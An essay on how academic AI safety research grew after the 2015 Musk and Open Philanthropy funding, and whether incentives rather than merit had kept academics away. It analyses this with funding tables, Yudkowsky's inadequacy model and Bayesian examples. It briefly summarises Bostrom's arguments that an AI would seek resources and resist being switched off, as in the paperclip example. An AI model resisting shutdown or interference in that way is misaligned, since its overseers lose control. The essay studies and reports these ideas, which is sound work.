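# Academic uptake of AI safety after the 2015 funding, and whether incentives had held it back

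## What changed in 2015

AI safety is research on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliable and under human direction. Alignment, one part of it, aims to make a system pursue the goals its designers intend. Before 2015 very few people worked on either under those names. Most of them worked at two small institutes, and no funder ran a grant programme to attract university scientists. In January 2015 the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million to start one. Other funders followed, and over the next few years growing numbers of university researchers applied for the money, set up centres and published on the subject. People disagree about why academics had not entered the field earlier. One interpretation of the timing is that they had stayed away because the subject brought them no grants, publications or standing, not because they thought it unimportant.

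### Before the money

The worry about machines escaping human control is much older than the field of AI safety. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) begins its history with Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The paper treats most twentieth-century writing on the subject as speculation and dates the start of formal work to the 2000s, with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a safe advanced AI. The institute later turned to the dangers of such a system, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It was funded by donations and was not part of a university.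 Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005.

FHI was the closest thing AI safety had to an academic home, but it was small. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a small part of a donation of more than £70 million from the IT entrepreneur James Martin paid for a few people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers, who at first worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement and turned towards AI only in the early 2010s. Staff had temporary contracts, did not have to teach, and felt less and less pressure to publish in the ordinary way. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Such ideas would have done little to help a young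 computer scientist who needed a permanent post elsewhere.

Funding was small too. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2015 review by Open Philanthropy, put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each and mentioned only "a couple of other new organizations" besides. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, became the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety after 2015. Its staff already knew the arguments for taking the risk seriously, and they had begun by trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with those arguments. In early 2014 they interviewed three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State. A year later, the staff concluded that the subject had received limited attention from the computer science community, apart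 from some discussions that the staff found unconvincing.

So far, "AI safety" has meant concern about machines far more capable than humans. If the term covers reliability in general, the early field was much larger. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) cites an operating-system kernel that programmers had checked mathematically against its specification, several attempts to verify neural networks, and a 1994 paper in which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. It also cites a panel on the long-term future of AI that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened in 2008–09. It is therefore roughly right that academics ignored runaway superintelligence before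 2015, but they were already working on making software do what its designers specified. The distinction matters here because the new money went to both kinds of research.

### A book, a conference and a letter

AI had changed by 2015. From 2012, better hardware let researchers train much larger neural networks, a technique known as deep learning. Within a few years these systems were recognising images well and playing Atari games at human level. Burden and colleagues treat this as a break in the history of the subject. In much of the earlier work, researchers had reasoned about an idealised agent that maximises expected value, without considering any particular machine.

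Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought together the older arguments and relied mainly on two of them. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be more benevolent. Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with very different goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Bostrom's usual example combines the two. A system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who interferes. The book became a bestseller, and Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Burden and colleagues say only that the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. Peter (2016), a blogger who followed the field, was more confident, and in *The AI Safety Landscape*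 credited the book with catalysing much of the shift in attitudes. Peter contrasted Yudkowsky's complaint, made two and a half years earlier, that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on these risks with a 2016 conference where a MIRI talk and a talk by a mainstream AI researcher were hard to tell apart. This is one observer's impression, but it was written at the time and does not treat funding as the start of the shift.

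The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, then brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme, preserved in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), shows how far the organisers went to make the subject respectable. The scientific committee included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, Russell, and the president of the main international AI conference, Francesca Rossi. The organisers kept journalists out and forbade participants to repeat one another's remarks. One session covered economics, another law and ethics, and a third how and when human-level AI might come. Only the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" addressed the scenario that concerned MIRI and FHI. Bostrom and Musk spoke at it,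 and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. FLI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, paid for the meeting.

An open letter followed within a week. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates it to 11 January and counts over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first to sign. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning, are listed among the prominent signatories. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time *AI Magazine* covered it that winter.

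What had these people put their names to? The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. The signatories recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". Neither superintelligence nor extinction comes up. The longer document of the same title, by Russell and colleagues, ranges from forecasts of job losses and the liability of self-driving cars to autonomous weapons and privacy. For computer scientists it lists four kinds of problem:

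- verification: did I build the system right?
- validity: did I build the right system?
- security: can an outsider manipulate it?
- control: if I built it wrong, can I fix it?

The second part, on long-term priorities, covers machines that surpass humans. Russell and colleagues argue that the chance of such machines need only be more than negligible to justify a modest investment, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. A researcher could therefore sign in good conscience and still think MIRI's concerns far-fetched.

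Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not know how many of the letter's signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control. Its staff wrote that if they did, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously, and that if they had instead signed without thinking hard about the question, this was also a reason for concern, because the people best placed to examine the risk were not examining it. The point about inattention is fair, but the argument reaches the same conclusion whatever the signatories thought, so it is not evidence of what they thought. The letter is therefore weak evidence that leading academics had privately considered the subject important all along.

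### The money and what it built

Musk's $10 million gift followed on 15 January, four days after the letter. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. Musk gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The first public endorsements by eminent academics came before anyone had announced a grant, so the prospect of one cannot explain them. However, signing a letter takes far less time than carrying out a research programme.

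FLI then invited proposals. Open Philanthropy followed the process closely and added $1,186,000 of its own, because it judged that good applications would otherwise fail for lack of funds. Its account of the grant, *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), was published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator with which it was then closely linked. It describes the call as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. On 1 July 2015 FLI named 37 winning teams out of nearly 300 applicants. The teams shared about $7 million, and FLI held $4 million of Musk's gift in reserve. Some of the money went to groups already in the field. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) announced £1 million for FHI and CSER, about a fifth of the $7 million at the 2015 exchange rate.

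Cambridge's next success is harder to explain by dedicated funding, meaning money reserved for work on AI safety. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a general funder of research, gave the university £10 million (about $15 million) over ten years for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who had helped to develop the proposal at CSER, explains in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the Trust had called for "bold, disruptive thinking" and had not specified AI. The grant was larger than Musk's entire gift. Evidently a conventional funder would pay for work in this area by the end of 2015, at least when the applicants widened the remit to include autonomous weapons and the nature of intelligence. It is unclear whether the same proposal would have won in 2012.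 Ó hÉigeartaigh presented the centre as building on the agenda from Puerto Rico. He expected about ten new postdoctoral posts, with research positions most likely to begin in April 2017. He thought one of the most important things about the centre was that ten years of funding would help talented people to expect lasting careers in the area.

A week later a group that included Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a non-profit research company that would compete with universities at least as much as it funded them. The founders said that their backers had committed $1 billion, a figure that chronologies of AI safety funding sometimes overemphasize. The company expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the sum in the next few years, and it set nothing aside specifically for safety research (OpenAI, 2015). It later disclosed that Musk had pressed for a number much bigger than $100 million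 "to avoid sounding hopeless", and that the non-profit had eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else (OpenAI, 2024).

In 2016 Open Philanthropy decided to make AI risk a major priority. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, whose own views had changed a lot by then, explained the decision in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the fields of AI and machine learning "culturally and institutionally" gave researchers little incentive to engage with potential risks. This was his impression after many conversations with people in the field, and he did not try to test it. He also wrote that his own biggest reservation over the years had been doubt that anyone could do useful technical work so long before the technology existed. If a sympathetic funder had this doubt, busy professors might have had it too, and it could have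 kept them away even if grants had been available.

The new priority soon led to a new research centre. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Russell. Russell already had roughly $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from Leverhulme, but he had committed or would soon commit most of it. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money. He thought a fully funded centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over a further five years.

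Russell's case is about as clear as any from the period of funding letting an academic act on an existing interest. He had spoken about these risks before any grant existed but lacked the money to hire. Open Philanthropy backed him because it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was so focused on the problem, so his case is weak evidence about colleagues who had shown no interest.

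### How fast spending grew

The figures usually quoted for this period come from MIRI. A chart in Andrew Critch's slides, *Superintelligence alignment as the world's top research priority*, puts worldwide spending on AI control and alignment at $2.62 million in 2014, $6.86 million in 2015 and $8.86 million in 2016. Critch, who worked at both MIRI and the Berkeley centre, credits the data to Sebastian Farquhar of the Global Priorities Project. Farquhar's own count, published by AI Impacts in February 2017 as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, differs a good deal from these figures.

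| Spending, $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch: technical research | 0.95 | 4.05 | 5.25 | – |
| Critch: related efforts | 1.67 | 2.81 | 3.61 | – |
| Critch: combined | 2.62 | 6.86 | 8.86 | – |
| AI Impacts: total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.5 (forecast) |

On Critch's chart, technical research more than quadrupled in 2015, while "related efforts", which he does not define, grew by about two thirds. The money was spread thinly, with a median of $100,000 a year for technical projects and $57,000 for related ones. Critch marks no year as a projection, but his slides mention the Berkeley centre, so he cannot have finished them before the second half of 2016. If he showed them before the end of that year, the last column includes money not yet spent. In Farquhar's series, only 2017 is a forecast, and he calls it a very loose guess.

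The two counts disagree most about 2015. Farquhar tried to count money in the year researchers spent it. Because grants take months to pass through university offices, he assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Critch's chart shows a larger figure for 2015, probably because it counts grants in the year they were awarded. Farquhar's zero may be a little too low, since FLI expected most projects to start by September 2015, but his method is better for showing when work took place.

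Critch's and Farquhar's figures suggest different causes for the growth in 2015. Critch's show a leap just when Musk's money appeared. Farquhar's show spending nearly doubling that year, before the FLI grants had paid for any work. AI Impacts attributes most of that rise to growth at MIRI and to the first researchers in industry, neither of which involved academics responding to a grant programme. Universities began contributing to the growth in 2016.

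These totals also don't measure how many academics took up the subject. Farquhar estimated the cost of each industry researcher at roughly $300,000 a year, so when someone left a non-profit for DeepMind or OpenAI, as several key people did, the spending total rose although nobody new had entered the field. He also counted only self-described AI safety projects and those that insiders described to him as AI safety, which left out people who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons. Relabelling, which means describing work one would have done anyway in the terms a funder is paying for, would therefore appear in the data as growth. An example would be a professor of software verification who won an FLI grant in 2015 and carried on much as before.

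### The disputed question

Academic work on AI safety grew after money for it arrived. Does this show that incentives, and not judgments of merit, had kept academics away? The sequence alone cannot settle it, because too much happened at once. Between 2012 and 2016 machine learning began to work, a bestseller put the risks in front of people who had never heard of them, famous researchers signed a letter that made the subject respectable, and funders started to pay. Someone who took up AI safety in 2016 had lived through all of it. There are four main explanations of the earlier absence, and different ones may hold for different people:

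- Merit explanation: academics stayed away because they judged the question, or the existing work on it, not worth pursuing.
- Incentives explanation: academics stayed away because the work brought no grants, publications or standing, whatever they thought of its importance.
- Inattention explanation: most academics had never considered the question, so they had neither rejected it nor felt any deterrent.
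- Ripeness explanation: the question became workable only when AI itself advanced, and until then it was reasonable to leave it alone.

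## The argument from uptake to suppressed interest, and its rivals

People who blame incentives often argue, in short, that researchers took up AI safety as soon as someone paid them, so they must have been interested all along. The full argument has seven steps.

1. Before 2015, work on AI safety brought academics almost no grants, publications or standing, and very few of them did any.
2. In 2015 funders began to pay for the work and eminent researchers endorsed it. Many academics applied for the money, and more of them took up the subject in the following years.
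3. The money and the endorsements changed what the work paid. They did not change how important the question was.
4. Academics who had judged the question not worth pursuing would not have entered the field just because the pay improved.
5. Therefore most of those who entered had been interested already, and the lack of reward had suppressed their interest.
6. Experts' neglect of a question is evidence against its importance only if the neglect reflects their judgment.
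7. Therefore the neglect before 2015 was little or no evidence that AI safety was unimportant.

Steps 1 and 2 are roughly what happened. Step 3 is true of the money and the endorsements, but it leaves out everything else that changed between 2012 and 2016, most importantly AI itself. If neural networks had made the question workable, academics had a new reason to enter the field as well as new funding. Step 4 is doubtful. A professor with students to support will often apply for money to do work that seems merely decent, and the 2015 grants covered ordinary reliability research that many computer scientists already valued. Step 5 would not follow even if steps 1 to 4 were all true. Academics who had never thought about AI safety had no suppressed interest in it, even though they had not rejected it. And what was true of the applicants may not be true of the much larger number of academics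 who never applied.

A rush of applicants can reflect suppressed interest, where researchers already cared about a question but lacked the money to work on it, or purchased interest, where they took it up only for the money. The incentives explanation covers both, but to reach step 5 its supporters have to show that interest existed before the money. Step 7 requires much less, because even if academics chose their topics purely for reward and had no opinion about AI safety, their neglect would not be evidence against it.

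### A project needs two willing parties

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) gives the best-known theory of how a whole profession can neglect something important. The book is about when outsiders can expect to know better than experts and institutions, and it begins with the stock market. An ordinary investor cannot predict the average movement of Microsoft's share price, because better-informed people will already have traded on anything she might notice. Economists call such a price efficient. By contrast, if eager buyers push house prices in a town too high, a sceptic cannot profit by selling houses she doesn't own, so the mistake persists. Yudkowsky calls this market inexploitable. He calls a part of society adequate when people have already taken the obvious opportunities to do some particular good there, such as saving lives cheaply.

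He argues that research can be both inadequate and inexploitable, and uses a toy model to show how. In the model, a project goes ahead only if an academic wants to do it and a grantmaker wants to fund it.

Academics want citations. Suppose that whenever there is an obvious chance to get 80 citations for 40 days' work, somebody in the field takes it. The field's threshold, meaning the rate at which somebody is practically certain to take an opportunity, is then two citations per workday. Most research gets far fewer. The average might be ten citations for a year's work, and many papers that take a year get three.

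Yudkowsky first supposes that these academics have benevolent funders, who will pay for anything that buys a year of healthy life (a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY) for $100. Every project that offers enough citations and enough QALYs gets done. A project that would produce 1,000 QALYs per dollar but few citations goes undone, however obvious it is. But a single researcher who cares about QALYs and can accept fewer citations is enough to get it done, since a funder will gladly pay. A second such researcher can take the next most neglected project, at perhaps 500 QALYs per dollar, and a few altruists can work down the list this way.

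Next, he supposes that funders want prestige. At least one of them will always pay $50,000 to see its name next to Stephen Hawking's, so a dollar buys 20 microHawkings, or millionths of a Hawking. A project now needs to yield both two citations per workday and 20 microHawkings per dollar. Suppose a project would yield 100 QALYs per dollar but meets neither requirement. If a few altruistic researchers join the field and want to do it, no grantmaker will fund them. If a few altruistic grantmakers join instead, they find no qualified researcher. One altruist can fix either failure but not both, and nobody gains by changing course alone, so the situation is a Nash equilibrium.

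Yudkowsky concedes that some projects that pass both tests will still not happen, because academia matches researchers to funders much less efficiently than a stock exchange matches buyers to sellers. A more serious problem for this question is that his model describes academics who are seeking tenure. Professors who already have tenure can accept losing some citations, and AI had many such professors before 2015. The model therefore explains the absence of doctoral students and junior staff from AI safety better than the absence of tenured professors.

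Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers before 2015 behaved like the academics in the model. In *Hero Licensing*, a bonus chapter of the book written as a dialogue set in 2010, the character named after him says that worries about machines smarter than people had been around for a long time, "not visibly shifting research priorities". He adds that plenty of people had thought about superintelligence at some point, but very few chose their daily technical work because of it. Another character objects that economists who study unemployment and philosophers who study machine ethics should count too. Yudkowsky's character replies that their work does not help anyone specify goals for a system cleverer than its makers. If he is right that many people had thought about the question and done nothing, ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. But the dialogue does not rule out that they thought about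 it and decided it was not worth their time.

### When a funder and famous signatories arrive together

The model makes a fairly definite prediction about 2015. An imaginary safety project takes 100 days and costs $100,000. It would earn 50 citations and a fifth of a Hawking, so it fails both tests by a wide margin. The table shows what happens to it under different conditions. All the figures are invented except Yudkowsky's thresholds.

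| Situation | Citations per workday (needs 2) | MicroHawkings per dollar (needs 20) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | 0.5 | 2 | Nobody does it |
| A rich funder who ignores prestige | 0.5 | no longer matters | Only an altruistic academic does it |
| Famous endorsers, but no new funder | 2.5 | 15 | Academics are willing, but nobody pays |
| Funder and endorsers together | 2.5 | no longer matters | It goes ahead |

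Musk's gift removed the need for prestige on the funders' side. The open letter helped on the researchers' side, because endorsement by well-known researchers makes a subject easier to publish on and more likely to attract citations. Neither would have achieved much alone, but the model predicts that together they would produce a sudden response, even if nobody's beliefs changed.

Ordinary funders should follow later, as the subject gains prestige from supporters like Hawking, who signed the letter. The Leverhulme Trust's grant to Cambridge fits this prediction, but it fits several other explanations equally well. The first academics to move should be those whose work was already close to the thresholds, so the model predicts relabelling at the start. Uptake may also outlast the original grants, because each new researcher might cite the others, and a large enough field can keep its members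 above two citations a day without Musk's funding.

In this model, academics would have stayed away from AI safety before 2015 and entered afterwards even if all of them had thought the subject silly. The model therefore provides good support for step 7, that the earlier neglect was poor evidence, but none for step 5, that interest had been there all along.

It also makes incentives harder to distinguish from inattention. In Yudkowsky's account, researchers may be too busy with work that brings rewards ever to think about a more useful project. He does not imagine them considering it and turning it down for selfish reasons. Such a researcher would honestly tell an interviewer that the question had never come up, even though incentives were the cause.

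### How easily one can find a broken system

Anyone who knows this theory can apply it to almost anything. Academics constantly complain about pressure to publish, so one can always blame bad incentives when they ignore one's favourite subject. Yudkowsky warns that "Find one thing to deride, conclude inadequacy" is not a good rule, and someone who detects inadequacy everywhere has learned nothing about any particular case.

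He had made the mistake himself. Before physicists found the Higgs boson, he bet $25 at even odds that they never would. Experiments had already ruled out 90% of its possible mass range, and he had read attacks on string theory that persuaded him modern theoretical physics might not be sound enough to predict a new kind of particle. Physicists then found the boson in the remaining 10%, so he paid the bet and raised his opinion of them.

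The book's discussion of babies who died of liver damage in American hospitals also contains a useful test of whether the system stayed as it was because parents did not really care. When it was illegal to sell the safer feed, Omegaven, across state lines, some parents drove for hours every month to buy it in Boston. Such extraordinary efforts should have been rare if parents did not care, so indifference does not explain why the system stayed the same.

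The same test applies to suppressed interest. If many academics cared about AI safety and only the lack of reward held them back, some should have made sacrifices to work on it before 2015. A few did, including Russell and Bostrom, but Open Philanthropy knew of nobody comparable to Russell in mainstream computer science. It therefore seems unlikely that many academics cared strongly. A larger group may have had a mild interest, too weak to justify any sacrifice, and they would have moved quickly once none was needed.

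### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations of the earlier absence agree about the one fact everybody cites, that researchers applied for the money. They differ more elsewhere.

| Evidence | Merit | Incentives | Inattention | Ripeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications when money appears | Few, unless the call is broad enough for work people already value | Many, at once | Many, once publicity reaches people | Many, if the call comes after the technical advance |
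| Opinions held before the money | Question unimportant, or existing work poor | Often favourable if interest was suppressed; indifferent if funders purchased it | Mostly none | Perhaps important, but too early |
| Persistence after grants end | Poor | Poor, unless citations and jobs now reward the work | Good among those the arguments persuaded | Good while AI keeps advancing |
| Topics that grow | Those nearest to existing research | Those that funders name | Those that the book and the letter described | Those that new systems make testable |
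| Growth where no dedicated money went | Little | Little, until standing spreads | Wherever people heard the arguments | Wherever people use the new systems |

Whether academics keep working on AI safety after their grants end is a poor test of whether their interest was sincere, because we would expect almost the same behavior whether merit or incentives drew them to the subject. An academic who cared about AI safety all along but could not afford to work on it in 2012 would not be able to afford it in 2020 either if the money had gone, so a collapse after the grants ended would not show that the interest had been fake. Continued work is not good evidence of sincerity either, because a professor who has trained five students in a subject and published on it has good selfish reasons to continue.

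A count of who keeps publishing academic papers also can't distinguish people who lost interest from any who left because the question had come to seem urgent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how people in the field built their own system outside the universities, where young researchers find training and money and publish their work quickly. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years feel they cannot stand around writing.

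Opinions from before 2015 are the best way to tell whether merit or incentives kept researchers away, at least if they gave those opinions when no money was at stake. But the merit explanation has two versions, and a single survey question may not separate them. Researchers may have thought the problem unimportant, or they may have thought the existing work on it was poor. A computer scientist who thought it important to control advanced AI, but thought MIRI's work on it was poor, would have stayed away on the merits. The same person would have applied when a call for proposals invited other approaches, without having changed their mind or being especially eager for money.

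Separating ripeness from incentives requires looking at places the money never reached. *The role of academia in AI safety*, an essay that urges AI safety researchers to make their subject a respected academic field, makes the case for ripeness in general terms. It grants that academia is slow, bureaucratic and prone to races to publish, but argues that when academics fail to make concrete advances, the usual reason is that science is very hard, not that the incentives fail to push them. On this view, an academic could have done little of use about advanced AI in 2005, when no system resembled the ones people feared. Yudkowsky disagrees. In the better world he imagines in *Hero Licensing*, people had done serious technical work on alignment since the 1960s, and someone had found Yudkowsky's theory of rational choice by 1971, two years after the philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle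 that prompts it. The example is fair because a theory of choice does not need a large neural network, but it doesn't show that work could have started as early on the many parts of safety research that study how trained systems behave.

Growth in safety research without dedicated money is hard to measure. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* tries to estimate how much is contributed by academics outside effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which many AI safety researchers come. It counts technical AI research and applies a discount, because only some of that work makes systems safer in practice. By the essay's own account, none of the numbers in the calculation is obvious. A mild discount implies that academics were doing a great deal of safety research that nobody had paid them to call by that name, while a severe one implies that they were doing hardly any.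 Someone who already favours the incentives explanation will be inclined to choose the severe discount.

Finally, academics may not have been at fault for ignoring AI safety. A reader who commented on *Hero Licensing* argued that academics cannot refute every idea, so people who want their attention must first show that an idea deserves it. Physicists, the reader suggested, would get little done if they carefully assessed every crank's claims. On this account, computer scientists had no duty to read MIRI's papers, and those who ignored them were using their time sensibly, even if the papers were good. Another reader answered that a profession is inadequate in exactly Yudkowsky's sense if it ignores ideas because outsiders are rude or use odd jargon. Both readers can be right, since it may be reasonable for each professor to ignore an unfamiliar institute and still a pity that they all did.

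### A worked example in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence should move someone who begins undecided. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the logic of missing evidence, states the idea in words: explanations that gave a higher probability to what happened gain, at the expense of those that gave it a lower one. In symbols, for an explanation H and evidence E,

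P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E),

where P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the explanations under consideration.

Suppose that merit, incentives and inattention each have a prior probability of one third, and that a funder then announces a programme and receives many applications. This outcome is very likely if the incentives explanation is right, say 0.9. It is also likely under inattention, at 0.8, since publicity for the programme would reach people who had never heard of the subject. A fair figure for merit is 0.6, which is higher than one might expect, because academics always need money, the call was broad, and even a large number of applications can come from a small part of a profession. These numbers, like the others in the example, are illustrations and not estimates.

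| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of many applications | Probability after the applications | Likelihood of a favourable earlier survey | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Incentives | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Inattention | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.29 |

The middle column of results shows each likelihood divided by their sum, 2.3. The incentives explanation is now slightly ahead, but its probability has risen only from 0.33 to 0.39, which is too little to justify changing one's mind. Applications alone barely help to distinguish the explanations, because they were likely under all three.

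Now suppose that in a survey taken before the money, researchers already called the question important. That would be surprising if they had rejected it on the merits (0.1), expected if they had been interested but unrewarded (0.6), and fairly surprising if they had never thought about it (0.3). Multiplying each of these likelihoods by the corresponding one for the flood of applications gives 0.06 for merit, 0.54 for incentives and 0.24 for inattention. Dividing by their sum, 0.84, gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.64 and 0.29. The survey favours incentives over merit by six to one, whereas the applications favoured them by only three to two.

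If the surveyed researchers had not called the question important, the likelihoods would have been 0.9 for merit, 0.4 for incentives and 0.7 for inattention. The final probabilities would then have been 0.37 for merit, 0.25 for incentives and 0.38 for inattention. If the 2015 call had drawn only a trickle of applications, the likelihoods would have been 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, and the probability of merit would have risen immediately to 0.57. A weak response to the call would thus have shifted the probabilities a good deal, far more than the strong response did.

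This is why it matters to write the likelihoods down before looking at the evidence. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* describes how, in February 1942, the California politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was the most ominous sign of all, because it suggested they were waiting for the right moment. Sabotage would have convinced him as well, so nothing could have counted in their favour. Someone who believes interest was suppressed would make the same mistake if they took many applications as proof of hidden enthusiasm but would have taken few as proof of how badly the subject's reputation had frightened people.

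The example makes the incentives explanation look stronger than it should by leaving out ripeness. Suppose we add ripeness with an equal prior, a likelihood of 0.8 for many applications and a likelihood of 0.5 for the favourable survey, since a researcher can easily think a question important but too early to work on. After both pieces of evidence, the probabilities are 0.44 for incentives, 0.32 for ripeness, 0.19 for inattention and 0.05 for merit. Incentives are still the most probable explanation, but adding ripeness brings them below one half, and on the ripeness explanation nobody's interest was suppressed and nobody behaved badly.

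The arithmetic also assumes that exactly one explanation is true and that, given that explanation, the survey and the applications are independent. Either assumption could be wrong. Professors may have stayed away because they doubted the field's merits, while their students stayed away because the professors controlled their careers. And if the researchers who answered the survey also later applied, the two results are partly the same evidence.

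### Whether to defer to the experts

This matters most to non-experts who have to decide what to believe. In 2014, nearly all the people who knew most about AI were working on something other than the risks Bostrom described. An outsider who found his arguments convincing had to decide whether that should make them less confident.

Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) gives the strongest case for saying yes. He argues that in nearly all cases one should believe what an idealised consensus of experts would believe, and give one's own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally competent person. In his first example, two such people, Adam and Beatrice, disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After a long discussion of all their reasons, Adam puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. Oliver, an onlooker who knows nothing about trees, has no reason to favour either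 of them, so his best estimate is 0.6. But Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable. Adam's reasons are already part of his 0.8, so giving them extra weight because they are his own would count them twice. Both should therefore move to 0.6.

The case becomes stronger as the number of people grows. If their errors are independent, the average of 10 guesses has an error about a third as large as that of a typical single guess, and the average of 100 has an error a tenth as large. The case is also stronger when the others know more than you do. Lewis compares a layman's judgment to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, since the sundial adds nothing once you have read the clock. His practical rule is to find the people best placed to answer the question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't.

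Lewis anticipates the reply that experts have bad incentives. He asks anyone who offers it "How are you better?" and thinks that most people have no good answer. Experts may have a bias that their critic shares. They may have a bias the critic lacks and still know so much more that they remain the better guide. Even if one profession is hopeless, another group may deserve deference before the critic does. This is a serious problem for anyone who argues that because academics had no reason to study AI safety, the people who did study it were right. MIRI had its own donors to please. Yudkowsky thinks its funding protected it from the usual pressures, but one would expect its founder to think so. The argument from uptake removes a reason to doubt that AI safety matters, but the case that it does matter still has to rest on the arguments about AI.

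Lewis also distinguishes experts who get a question wrong from a question that has no experts, and AI safety before 2015 looks more like the latter. Someone can know how to train a neural network without knowing what a machine far cleverer than people would do, and Karnofsky even said that no field had the relevant expertise. Lewis does not think this entitles people to rely on their own judgment, since they can still consult the nearest experts or ask whether a crowd of equally reasonable people would agree after looking into the matter. But he admits that choosing the right experts can be difficult. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would have said that no vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said that one was.

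In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis reduced his dispute with Yudkowsky to two claims he thought Yudkowsky needed: that experts fail fairly often in ways a careful outsider could improve on, and that outsiders can reliably tell when. He thought Yudkowsky's circle had a poor record, though he granted it "one big win (re. AI)". Carl Shulman, also commenting, thought that Yudkowsky had had striking successes but too often assumed that a field was dysfunctional, and that he should check more carefully for good reasons behind what experts do. Lewis's concession about AI helps Yudkowsky less than it seems to. If it rests on academics later taking up the subject, its value depends on why they did, which is the point in dispute.

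*The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, a paper that models inferences from silence with a Bayesian network, proposes that the strength of such evidence depends on the silent person's motives and constraints. When people fail to deny an unflattering claim, listeners usually conclude that it is true. They are right to, because the accused would like to deny it and the obligation to be accurate is most likely what stops them. Similarly, if a researcher would have gained money and standing by calling AI safety important but kept quiet, the silence suggests disbelief. Before 2015, however, a researcher stood to gain nothing by saying so and might have lost some respect. That is an obvious explanation for the silence that has nothing to do with belief, so the silence is weak evidence of disbelief.

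The silence of many experts is not much stronger evidence than the silence of one if the same thing kept them all quiet. Lewis makes this point about religion. He says that widespread belief in God is less impressive than it sounds because most people did not reach the belief independently, and that the fact that most philosophers of religion believe in God may only show who chooses to study the field. Similarly, computer scientists who ignored AI safety in 2014 because their colleagues did had not each judged the subject independently.

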